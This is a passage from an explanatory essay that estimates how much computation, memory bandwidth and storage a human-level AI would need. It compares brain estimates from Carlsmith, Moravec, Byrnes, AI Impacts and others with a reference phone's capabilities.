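That makes roughly 10 million steps per millisecond. Each step has one multiplication and one addition, so one neuron requires about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and 100 billion require about 2×10²¹. The reference phone, which sustains 5×10¹² operations per second, could run 250 such neurons.

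The complexity came mainly from the NMDA receptor, a type of channel that stays open for a relatively long time and that simple models leave out. When the researchers removed its effects from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Each neuron may do less useful computation than the figure of 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s suggests. Beniaguev's team expected that a smaller network might do the same job, and they were predicting both the voltage and the exact timing of spikes, which the brain may not need. Carlsmith remarks that predicting a hurricane would also take a supercomputer, yet nobody could use a hurricane as one. The team proposed a more direct test, in which a single living neuron would be taught a task that a network of this size can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, but Christiano is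 very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Chemical signals could also add to the total. Neurons release neuromodulators, substances that spread through the tissue and alter the activity of whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also help process information. Many of these processes are slow, so a program would seldom need to update them. Diffusing chemicals act over seconds or longer, and changes in gene activity take minutes. The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla has suggested that chemistry performs about a million computations per second in each neuron. That makes 10¹⁷ per second for the whole brain, no higher than the top of Carlsmith's range. The philosopher Paul Thagard arrived at 10²¹ by counting protein molecules as processors, though he acknowledged that this might not be legitimate.

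Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, also reached about 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2015. He modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type used to recognise images, with the dendrites acting as its filters. He considered his estimate a lower bound because it left out proteins, genes and glia. It places nearly all of the computation in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and contains more than half of its neurons. He also assumed that most neurons fire between 50 and 1,000 times a second. That is hard to reconcile with Lennie's calculation that an average of 13 times a second would need more energy than the entire body uses.

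### How the level of detail changes the answer

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what it would take to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures from their table:

| What the program represents | FLOP/s | Multiple of the phone's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 100 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 100,000 |
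| Concentrations of the chemicals in cells (the metabolome) | 10²⁵ | 10¹² |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10³⁰ |

The figures are rough. Carlsmith notes that the figure for individual spikes doesn't seem to fit the method behind the rest of the table, which would give 10¹⁹ operations per second (10¹⁵ elements × 10 operations each × 1,000 time steps per second). The table's figure is higher than his own range mainly because it includes operations for every synapse at every time step.

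In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants favoured a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and the metabolome, which would require 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The participants had a particular interest in emulation. Emulating a brain is also a stricter goal than matching its abilities, because the program has to work the way the brain does.

Much of the disagreement comes from what people assume in the absence of evidence. Some neuroscientists start with a simple model that has worked somewhere and want proof before adding detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof before leaving anything out. More data might not settle the matter quickly. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, the methods failed to explain how the chip processed information, even though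 the researchers could observe and change anything in it.

### Reasons the figure might be lower

Older estimates often assumed firing rates that now look too high. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and reported roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. With 0.1 to 1 signals per second instead of 100, the result is 2.5×10¹⁴ to 2.5×10¹⁵. Carlsmith found that estimates of this kind differ mostly because they assume different synapse counts and firing rates. Because the estimates share the same basic method, their rough agreement is weak evidence that the method is right.

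In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's three factors and moves each towards the low end of its range. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵. He argues that the higher number comes from an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and from a calculation that rounded up several quantities. The calculation also assumed that every neuron has the thousands of synapses typical of a pyramidal cell, but many have fewer.

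Byrnes prefers a firing rate of 0.1 per second, because the relevant average is over synapses and the fast-firing neurons that would raise it are small. He accepts one operation per spike, citing work in which the dendrites of pyramidal cells do little more than the logical operations AND and OR. A chip could do those with far less than one FLOP, though he suspects that dendrites do other things too.

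Multiplying Byrnes's preferred values gives 10¹³ operations per second. He treats 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper bound, partly because he would also divide the requirement by about 100 for a program that implements the brain's methods directly, though he admits he doesn't justify this reduction.

His first two changes have reasonable support. AI Impacts puts the synapse count at 1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴, which is nearer to his figure than to 10¹⁵, and Lennie's calculation gives a firing rate close to his. The evidence for one operation per spike is much weaker, because that figure depends on how much dendrites contribute, and the experiments on NMDA receptors suggest that dendrites could contribute a lot.

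Byrnes also discounts the cerebellum. He sees it as a workaround for slow signals in nerve fibres, a problem that chips don't have. If he is right, an estimate like Dettmers's mostly counts operations that a computer could skip.

### What large brain simulations have achieved

Supercomputer simulations show how much computing power it takes in practice to follow neurons and synapses one by one. *CORTEX* (2024) lists several from the preceding years, including an IBM simulation of 1.6 billion neurons, on the scale of a cat's brain, and a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion. It reported that nobody had yet simulated a whole brain at human scale, combining the cortex, the cerebellum and the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain).

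*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain and compares it with two others. One of these, Digital Brain, has the same number of neurons but about half the synapses.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Sustained FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer | 7.3×10¹⁵ (estimated) |
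| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer | 2.4×10¹⁶ |

The mouse simulation used about 8×10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 2.8×10⁵ for CerebroSim. The two programs may have run at different speeds relative to a living brain, so the ratio of nearly 3,000 is only a rough guide to how much more computing power a detailed model needs. Still, the mouse simulation, with its physically detailed neurons, took nearly a third as much computing power as a simulation of a human-sized brain with simpler ones.

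CerebroSim's 2.4×10¹⁶ FLOP/s lies within Carlsmith's range, but it measures how fast the computer worked. A simulation running at a tenth of biological speed would need ten times as many FLOP/s to keep up with a real brain. In 2009 an IBM team estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Simulations of small brain circuits can already run faster than real time. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system that ran a model of a cortical microcircuit at 20 times biological speed.

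Communication and memory access, not arithmetic, limit the largest simulations. Each LineShine node can perform about 1.2×10¹⁴ FLOP/s at high precision, so 18,432 nodes have a combined peak of 2.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained about 1% of that. Feng and colleagues explain that spikes produce many small messages between processors, averaging 357 bytes each, while the network works efficiently only with messages of several thousand bytes. Synapse data are also scattered through memory, which slows access. To save space, the program can recreate synapses when it needs them instead of storing them all.

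The simulation is not a working mind. Feng and colleagues built their model from magnetic resonance images, which show the brain's regions and the pathways between them but not individual synapses. The program generates the detailed wiring itself, so the model contains nothing a person has learned. They present it as a tool for studying brain disorders and testing possible treatments.

Simulations have reproduced more of the behaviour of much smaller animals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe models of the worm *C. elegans* that reproduce specific behaviours in a simulated body, and models of the whole fruit-fly brain that reproduce the known activity of some circuits. A single GPU can simulate an insect's entire nervous system. For mammals, they say the main hardware limits are memory and the connections between processors. They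 also report that researchers lack the data to set the models' parameters, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

The worm shows how little computing power may have to do with it. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Running a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every one would take

302 × (1.2×10⁶) ≈ 3.6×10⁸ FLOP/s,

less than a thousandth of what the reference phone's graphics processor can do. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith in 2020 that no model captured even half of its behaviour.

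### The phone against the range

The table shows how long the reference phone would need, at its sustained 5×10¹² operations per second, to do the arithmetic for one second of brain activity.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Time on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low end, and the product of Byrnes's factors | 10¹³ | 2 seconds |
| Byrnes's conservative upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 20 seconds |
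| Middle of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁵ | 3.3 minutes |
| Carlsmith's high end | 10¹⁷ | 5.6 hours |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for individual spikes | 10¹⁸ | 2.3 days |
| Beniaguev's network for every neuron | 2×10²¹ | about 13 years |

At the lowest estimate, the phone runs at half human speed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough, it is 200 times too slow. These figures also assume that low-precision arithmetic is good enough. If the program had to solve Hodgkin–Huxley equations with 32-bit numbers, only the graphics processor's 10¹² FLOP/s would be usable, and one second of brain activity would take at least 28 hours at the high end of the estimates.

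Carlsmith's figures count only arithmetic and assume that memory and communication never slow the processor, but on a phone they would. Every spike that reaches a synapse requires that synapse's weight, and at one byte per weight the phone's 40 GB/s of bandwidth can deliver at most 4×10¹⁰ weights per second. Even the lowest estimate requires 10¹³ per second. A program that looked up the brain's synapses one spike at a time would therefore take at least 250 seconds, rather than two, to process one second of thought. To finish in two seconds, a program would have to use each number it fetches about 125 times.

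## Checking the count against vision, energy use and communication

Estimates based on counting neurons and synapses range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, mainly because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail a program has to reproduce. Researchers have tried other methods that depend less on that question. Some compare a part of the brain with a machine that can do the same job. Others start from the brain's energy supply or the rate at which signals move through it.

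### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its output to the brain along the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre carries information about one small patch of the image, such as a difference in brightness between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). Moravec assumed that the retina processes about ten images per second, which makes 10 million edge or motion detections. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

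10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

He then scaled up by size. In 1998 he used volume and put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina. A later version, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, uses weight instead. The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing circuitry 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000:

75,000 × 10⁹ = 7.5×10¹³ instructions per second.

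Moravec rounds this to 10¹⁴, or 100 million MIPS.

That allows each neuron only about 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. He was thinking of efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one. Carlsmith calls this approach the functional method.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and the computing power one program used doesn't establish how much chess requires. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes a 2018 remark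 by Christiano that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess far better than a person. If Christiano is right, the agreement between the chess comparison and Moravec's retina-based estimate is probably a coincidence.

An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, since some instructions only move or compare numbers. Katja Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, used a formula based on the performance of real computers to convert Moravec's 100 million MIPS to about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s. If each of the phone's low-precision operations can replace one of Moravec's instructions, its peak of 10¹³ operations per second is a tenth of what his estimate requires. If the work needs the general-purpose graphics processor, the phone is 100 times too slow, or 30 times by Grace's conversion.

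### The forecast of affordable hardware

Moravec used his estimate to forecast when computers costing about $1,000 would match the brain. He chose a low price because nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Computer performance seemed to be doubling every year in the late 1990s, and at that rate he expected suitable machines in the 2020s.

He later became more cautious. In a passage that Grace dates to 2009, he wrote that reductions in cost and size had slowed since 1990 and that home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS. He expected closing the remaining gap to take another 20 or 30 years. That gap was a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so his forecast implies one doubling every 18 to 27 months.

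Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found that prices in 2015 fitted the original forecast. She calculated that hardware that matched Moravec's figure for the brain already cost about $3 an hour. She also considered his $1,000 threshold too strict, since a machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million.

The 1998 version has held up well as a hardware forecast. The RTX 4090, a graphics card from 2022, peaks at 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s, close to Moravec's 10¹⁴, although the card alone cost more than $1,000. The forecast was less informative about software. Grace pointed out that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should have begun by 2015.

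### What the retina does besides finding edges

In his first step, Moravec assumes that detecting edges and motion is most of what the retina does. Carlsmith lists several other functions. The retina anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to light levels that vary by a factor of about a billion over a day. It also helps to suppress vision while the eyes jump between points.

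More recent models try to predict the actual spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve. Carlsmith uses two neural networks to estimate how much computing power this takes:

- Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on salamander cells. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, while the cells' own reliability was 0.8. It needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell if 2,500 cells share one network.
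- Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a network on primate cells, and it captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. It needs about 10⁵ FLOP for every 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell.

Simulating the whole retina, with its million ganglion cells, would require 10¹³ FLOP/s with the first network and 10¹⁴ with the second, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure. At its sustained speed, the reference phone could simulate one retina with the first network at only half the speed of a real retina.

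The first network's compute per cell depends heavily on how many cells it predicts. Predicting one cell takes 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s, but predicting 2,500 takes only 2.24×10¹⁰ in total, because they all use the same early layers. The requirement per cell is therefore more than 2,000 times lower with 2,500 cells than with one, and Carlsmith didn't know how many cells would be appropriate to assume.

Carlsmith suspects that both networks use more computing power than the retina's job requires. Their designers were trying to predict spikes accurately, not to find the smallest network that could do so. Ordinary image classifiers use only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to detect edges and name objects in larger pictures. If Moravec's figure for detecting edges and motion is right, the retina's other functions would have to raise the total at least 10,000-fold to match the networks' figures, which Carlsmith would find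 somewhat surprising. The retinal networks are incomplete, however, because they process only small black-and-white images and don't adapt to changes in light.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's second step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per gram as the retina. Carlsmith shows how the estimate changes when it is scaled by quantities other than mass.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From the salamander network, 10¹³ | From the primate network, 10¹⁴ |
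|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4×10³ to 10⁵ | 4×10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4×10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4×10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4×10³ | 4×10¹² | 4×10¹⁶ | 4×10¹⁷ |

Even the retina's weight is uncertain. Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams, 20 times Moravec's figure, perhaps partly because Moravec counted only the processing circuitry. With Sarpeshkar's figure, the brain is only 3,750 times as heavy as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 3.75×10¹² instructions per second, which is below the phone's sustained speed.

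Moravec argued for scaling by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so scaling by neuron count would underestimate the brain's computing power. Sandberg preferred to count neurons because the retina and the brain differ in structure. The retina also has fewer connections per neuron than the cortex and much less feedback, and it probably changes less with experience. Learning is therefore the most obvious thing an estimate based on the retina could miss.

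These differences could also make the estimate too high. Moravec thought that evolution had probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important for survival. The Foresight Institute makes a similar argument and adds that much of the brain is wiring. It divides the estimate by ten, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second. The phone's peak speed would be just enough if the bottom of that range were correct, but the factor of ten is a guess.

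### The visual cortex and image recognition

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, allows a similar comparison. Carlsmith uses EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses include the correct category about 95% of the time, similar to the result for a person who took the same kind of test. The network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

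Scaling this up requires two numbers that nobody has measured. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity that goes into this kind of recognition. The other is how much larger the network would have to be to recognise images as well as people do, since classifiers often fail on unfamiliar kinds of photographs. Carlsmith's middle guesses are 1% and a factor of 100. If the visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, 1% of it is between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

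- (10¹⁰ × 100) ÷ 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- (10¹⁰ × 100) ÷ 0.0001 = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

His other guesses give results from 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷.

There is some evidence that the network and the cortex do related work. Cells in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, respond to edges at particular angles, and so do units in the early layers of image classifiers. But much of the cells' activity has nothing to do with the picture. In one study of 307 such cells in monkeys, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of them. In that half it explained 28% on average, and a classifier's internal features could account for about half of what was explainable. Multiplying these figures gives

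0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 ≈ 7%

of the cells' activity.

It isn't clear what the remaining activity is for, or whether "share of the visual cortex" is a meaningful quantity. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. The choice of task also matters, because EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates several objects in one picture, uses 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith concludes only that the range from counting synapses probably isn't much too low.

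Other estimates use hearing and language. Eric Drexler, an engineer, estimated in 2019 that a speech recognition system needed 10⁹ FLOP/s to do a job that uses more than 0.1% of the brain, which suggests 10¹² for the whole brain. For a translation system he used 10¹¹ FLOP/s and 1%, which gives 10¹³. Kurzweil had earlier reached 10¹⁴ from software that locates sounds. The phone's peak speed would meet both of Drexler's estimates, but these calculations depend heavily on the share of the brain assigned to each task. If translation used 0.01% of the brain instead of 1%, the same system would imply 10¹⁵.

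### What the brain's energy supply allows

A limit from physics could rule out the highest estimates without anyone having to understand neurons. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, so the memory becomes more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder, or entropy, to fall, so the surroundings have to become more disordered by absorbing heat. Landauer's principle gives the minimum amount:

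energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. The brain operates at about 310 kelvins, or 37 °C, so the minimum is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. It uses at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which allows

20 ÷ (3×10⁻²¹) ≈ 7×10²¹ erasures per second.

This limits bit erasures, so converting it to a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that one FLOP is enough to replace whatever useful work the brain does for each bit it erases. Carlsmith compares this to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs from the amount of mortar in the old one. The calculation works if the old bridge was brick, but a steel bridge might have used hardly any mortar.

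If the brain did arithmetic as ordinary chips do, the limit would be even lower. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which would reduce the limit to about 9×10²⁰ operations per second. Current digital multiplier designs erase about 512 bits in an 8-bit multiplication, which would reduce it to about 10¹⁹.

In principle, a computer can avoid erasing anything, which is called reversible computing. For example, if it adds two numbers and keeps one along with the sum, it can recover the other, so it has lost no information. If the brain worked this way, it could do far more computation than the limit suggests. Christiano pointed out that evolution might have relied on reversible operations from the start if suitable mechanisms were available.

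Most of the experts who discussed the question with Carlsmith doubted that the brain does much reversible computing. Reversible hardware must waste almost no energy, whereas brains are warm, noisy and dependent on chemicals that diffuse through fluid. A single spike in the cortex uses 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT, the quantity that Landauer's formula multiplies by 0.693.

Christiano was also very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, to do work as useful as one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2×10²⁰ of these molecules per second, so if he is right, matching it would take at most about 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This argument depends more on a judgement about biology than on Landauer's principle.

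Carlsmith considers it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7×10²¹ FLOP/s, and puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. AI Impacts (2015) found published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸, so this upper limit would rule out the highest ones. It would also mean that matching the brain doesn't require simulating its chemistry at 10²⁵ FLOP/s or more. But it doesn't set a minimum, so it can't show that a phone is too slow.

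### Is the brain close to the limit?

Aguirre has used the same principle to argue for a high requirement. In a comment on his Metaculus question, he wrote that he would be surprised if neurons were not within a couple of orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. If the brain used 100 times the minimum energy per erasure, it would make 7×10¹⁹ erasures per second. If each erasure corresponded to one FLOP, the phone would need 7 million times its peak speed.

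Some biological machinery does come close to the thermodynamic minimum. Carlsmith cites a calculation that cells use only about ten times the minimum energy to assemble proteins. But he also cites a 1998 calculation by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum for each bit. Their result contradicts Aguirre's assumption more directly, because it concerns the cells that do the signalling.

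Byrnes replies that neurons spend much of their energy moving signals rather than computing. When a spike travels along an axon without an insulating sheath, pumps use energy in proportion to the axon's length. He also doubts that a spike represents millions of FLOP of unavoidable work. Aguirre's assumption would require even more, since a spike that uses 10¹⁰ kT, at 100 times the minimum energy per erasure, would correspond to about 140 million erasures.

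The point about axons is weaker than the point about the total energy of a spike. Carlsmith cites an estimate that spikes use 17% of the energy in grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies and synapses, so subtracting that share would hardly change the overall limit. But the figures for synapses and whole cells suggest that other signalling also uses far more energy than the minimum.

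The lowest estimates of the brain's computation imply that a 2020 phone chip uses less energy per useful operation than the brain does. At its sustained speed, the reference phone uses 4 watts for 5×10¹² operations per second, or 8×10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 270 million times Landauer's minimum. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it uses 2×10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation and is 40 times as efficient as the phone. If it does the equivalent of only 10¹³, it uses 2×10⁻¹² joules per operation, which is more than the phone uses.

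Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brain hardware, argues that the brain is efficient partly because it stores information where it computes. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Cannell says that graphics processors of about 2022 could do around 1,000 low-precision operations for every byte they fetched from memory. In the brain, synapses both store information and take part in the computation, so little data has to be fetched. He puts the brain's ratio of arithmetic to memory access near one to one. On this view, comparing operations per second overstates the phone's capability relative to the brain's.

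### Counting signals instead of operations

AI Impacts measured the brain by communication for a similar reason, using a benchmark for large computers called traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The computer creates a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines called edges, and searches through it. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second.

Nobody can run the benchmark on a brain, but Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, treats the brain as a graph already. Neurons are the points, synapses are the edges, and a spike crossing a synapse follows one edge. With 1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain's score is

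0.18 to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS.

The communication estimate counts spikes arriving at synapses, as does the count of the brain's operations, so it can't independently check the inputs to that count. It does allow a comparison with the communication speed of real computers. The supercomputer Sequoia had the best score in 2015, at 2.3×10¹³. By this estimate, the brain was between about one and thirty times as fast as Sequoia. Grace expected computers that matched the brain on this measure to cost $100 an hour by some time between 2022 and 2029.

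AI Impacts also converted the result to FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, its TEPS score would correspond to 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But there is little reason to expect the same ratio, since supercomputers are designed for different work than the brain does and are built from different parts.

Christiano counts information instead of edges. He assumes about 10 bits per spike and estimates that neurons send 10¹¹ bytes per second to nearby neurons and 10⁹ across the brain. The V100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, moves ten times as much data to and from its own memory and 300 times as much to other chips. Without other evidence about the brain, the natural guess would be that it also does no more computation than the V100.

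Comparing memory, by contrast, suggests a higher requirement. If each synapse stores about a byte, matching the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take the memory of roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together have far more computing power than one. Carlsmith did not check Christiano's figures and gives this method little weight.

### Why the phone does worse on communication

Suppose a phone stores each connection in 8 bytes, enough to record which neuron it leads to and how strong it is. At 40 GB/s, the phone can follow at most

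(4×10¹⁰) ÷ 8 = 5×10⁹ edges per second.

The brain's score is 3,600 to 128,000 times as high, even without allowing for the slower access to scattered data that held back CerebroSim.

On Moravec's measure, the phone is only 10 to 100 times too slow. It falls much further short of the brain in following separate connections, or edges, because it fetches data from memory far more slowly than it does arithmetic. Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second and AI Impacts' roughly 10¹⁴ edges per second amount to about one operation per edge, whereas the phone can do 2,000 operations at peak in the time it takes to fetch one edge.

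The two measures also assume different kinds of program. An edge detector applies the same few instructions to every patch of an image, so the chip can keep those instructions in its cache and fetch little from main memory except the image. The TEPS estimate assumes that every connection is different and that the program must look each one up when a spike reaches it.

Christiano's figure of 10¹¹ bytes per second is only 2.5 times the phone's memory bandwidth. It roughly matches the output of 10¹¹ neurons each firing once a second, if we count each spike once. TEPS counts each spike thousands of times, once for every synapse it reaches.

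If a program could calculate where each connection leads and fetch only its 4-bit strength, the phone's shortfall in TEPS would narrow to a factor of 225 to 8,000.

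## Estimating how much memory a human-level system needs

A phone cannot store each of the brain's connections individually. At half a byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 50 terabytes (50,000 gigabytes), and the reference phone has 5 gigabytes free. The phone could therefore run a human-level system only if that system needs far less storage than the brain appears to have. Estimates based on synapses range from tens to hundreds of terabytes, while tests of what people remember suggest about an eighth of a gigabyte.

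### Counting storage sites

Learning changes the strength of synapses, so one way to estimate the brain's memory is to multiply the number of synapses by the information each can hold. A synapse with N distinguishable strengths holds log₂ N bits if all the strengths are equally common.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated N from electron microscope images of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. They measured the heads of dendritic spines, because larger heads go with stronger synapses. To find out how precisely the brain sets head size, they compared pairs of synapses made by one axon on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in head size shows how imprecise the process is. In 17 such pairs, the two heads had nearly the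 same volume, with a typical spread of 8.3% around their mean.

Across the whole sample, the largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The team divided this range into steps just wide enough for an ideal observer to assign a spine to the right one of two neighbouring sizes 69% of the time. Each step then has to be about 17% larger than the one before, which gives

N = log 60 ÷ log 1.17 ≈ 26 sizes, and log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

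At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 59 TB and 10¹⁵ hold 590 TB.

The sample was small and came from one region in three rats. Errors in measuring the spines may have hidden finer precision, which would raise the estimate. But 26 sizes amount to 4.7 bits only if all are equally common, and most of the spines were small. Synapses are also so unreliable that one spike gives very little information about a synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to a tenth of the spikes it receives would need 1,306 spikes, or 22 minutes at one per second, to average out the noise to the observed precision. A program that only has to imitate the synapse for a few seconds might be able to store its strength less precisely.

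A synapse's location also carries information, since the brain can grow new connections. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* measures this information as the logarithm of the number of places where a new synapse could grow. If a new synapse could reach any of the brain's 86 billion neurons, recording its target would take about 36 bits, far more than recording its strength. If it could reach only 10,000 neurons, recording its target would take about 13 bits. The paper treats such figures as upper limits that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach. A network has to retrieve what it stores through its own spikes, and may recover much less. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) also finds that the storage needed per synapse depends on whether the record includes the synapse's coordinates and size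 as well as the neurons it joins.

### Measuring what people remember

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimated the information in people's long-term memory directly, without considering the brain's hardware. Its methods gave estimates of around 10⁹ bits, or 125 MB. (This is Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, not Rolf Landauer, the physicist behind Landauer's principle about erasing bits.)

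Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the main method. Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how much information got through. He analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple choice, so that even a vague memory would help. Many of them also compared people who had seen the material with people who had not, to allow for good guesses. Dividing the information retained by the study time gave about two bits per second for every kind of material. Someone who kept that up for 16 hours a day over 70 years would accumulate

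2 × (16 × 3,600) × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9×10⁹ bits,

or about 370 MB. Merkle considers the estimate accurate to within a factor of ten.

Trained memorisers are not much faster. The New York Times (2024) describes a contest in which players memorise ones and zeros for five minutes and recite them after a 15-minute break. The record holder memorised 1,467, or 4.9 bits per second. Even someone who permanently retained information at that rate would store less than 1 GB in a lifetime.

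Merkle notes that Landauer's tests don't cover working memory or skills such as riding a bicycle. They may also miss much of what people learn about how things look and sound. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits per second, according to The New York Times. Almost none of this becomes a memory that a person could report, but some of it presumably trains the visual system. Landauer replied to a 1988 critique with a paper whose title describes his figure as an estimate of what people remember, "not … underlying cognitive capacities".

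Language seems to need very little storage. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, with a range of 0.8 to 41 million. Nearly all of this is word meanings. Storing 40,000 words in a space of 300 dimensions, at one bit per dimension, takes 12 million bits, while grammar takes only about 700 bits. The estimate leaves out knowledge of which words tend to follow each other and how people use language in context.

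Merkle concluded that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than was available in 1988, if anyone knew how to organise it. This was an early version of the claim about phones. But the 286 that Yudkowsky mentioned can address only 16 MB, so even a requirement of 125 MB would rule it out, unless a program could do without most of what a person knows.

### Byrnes's 10 GB and his correction

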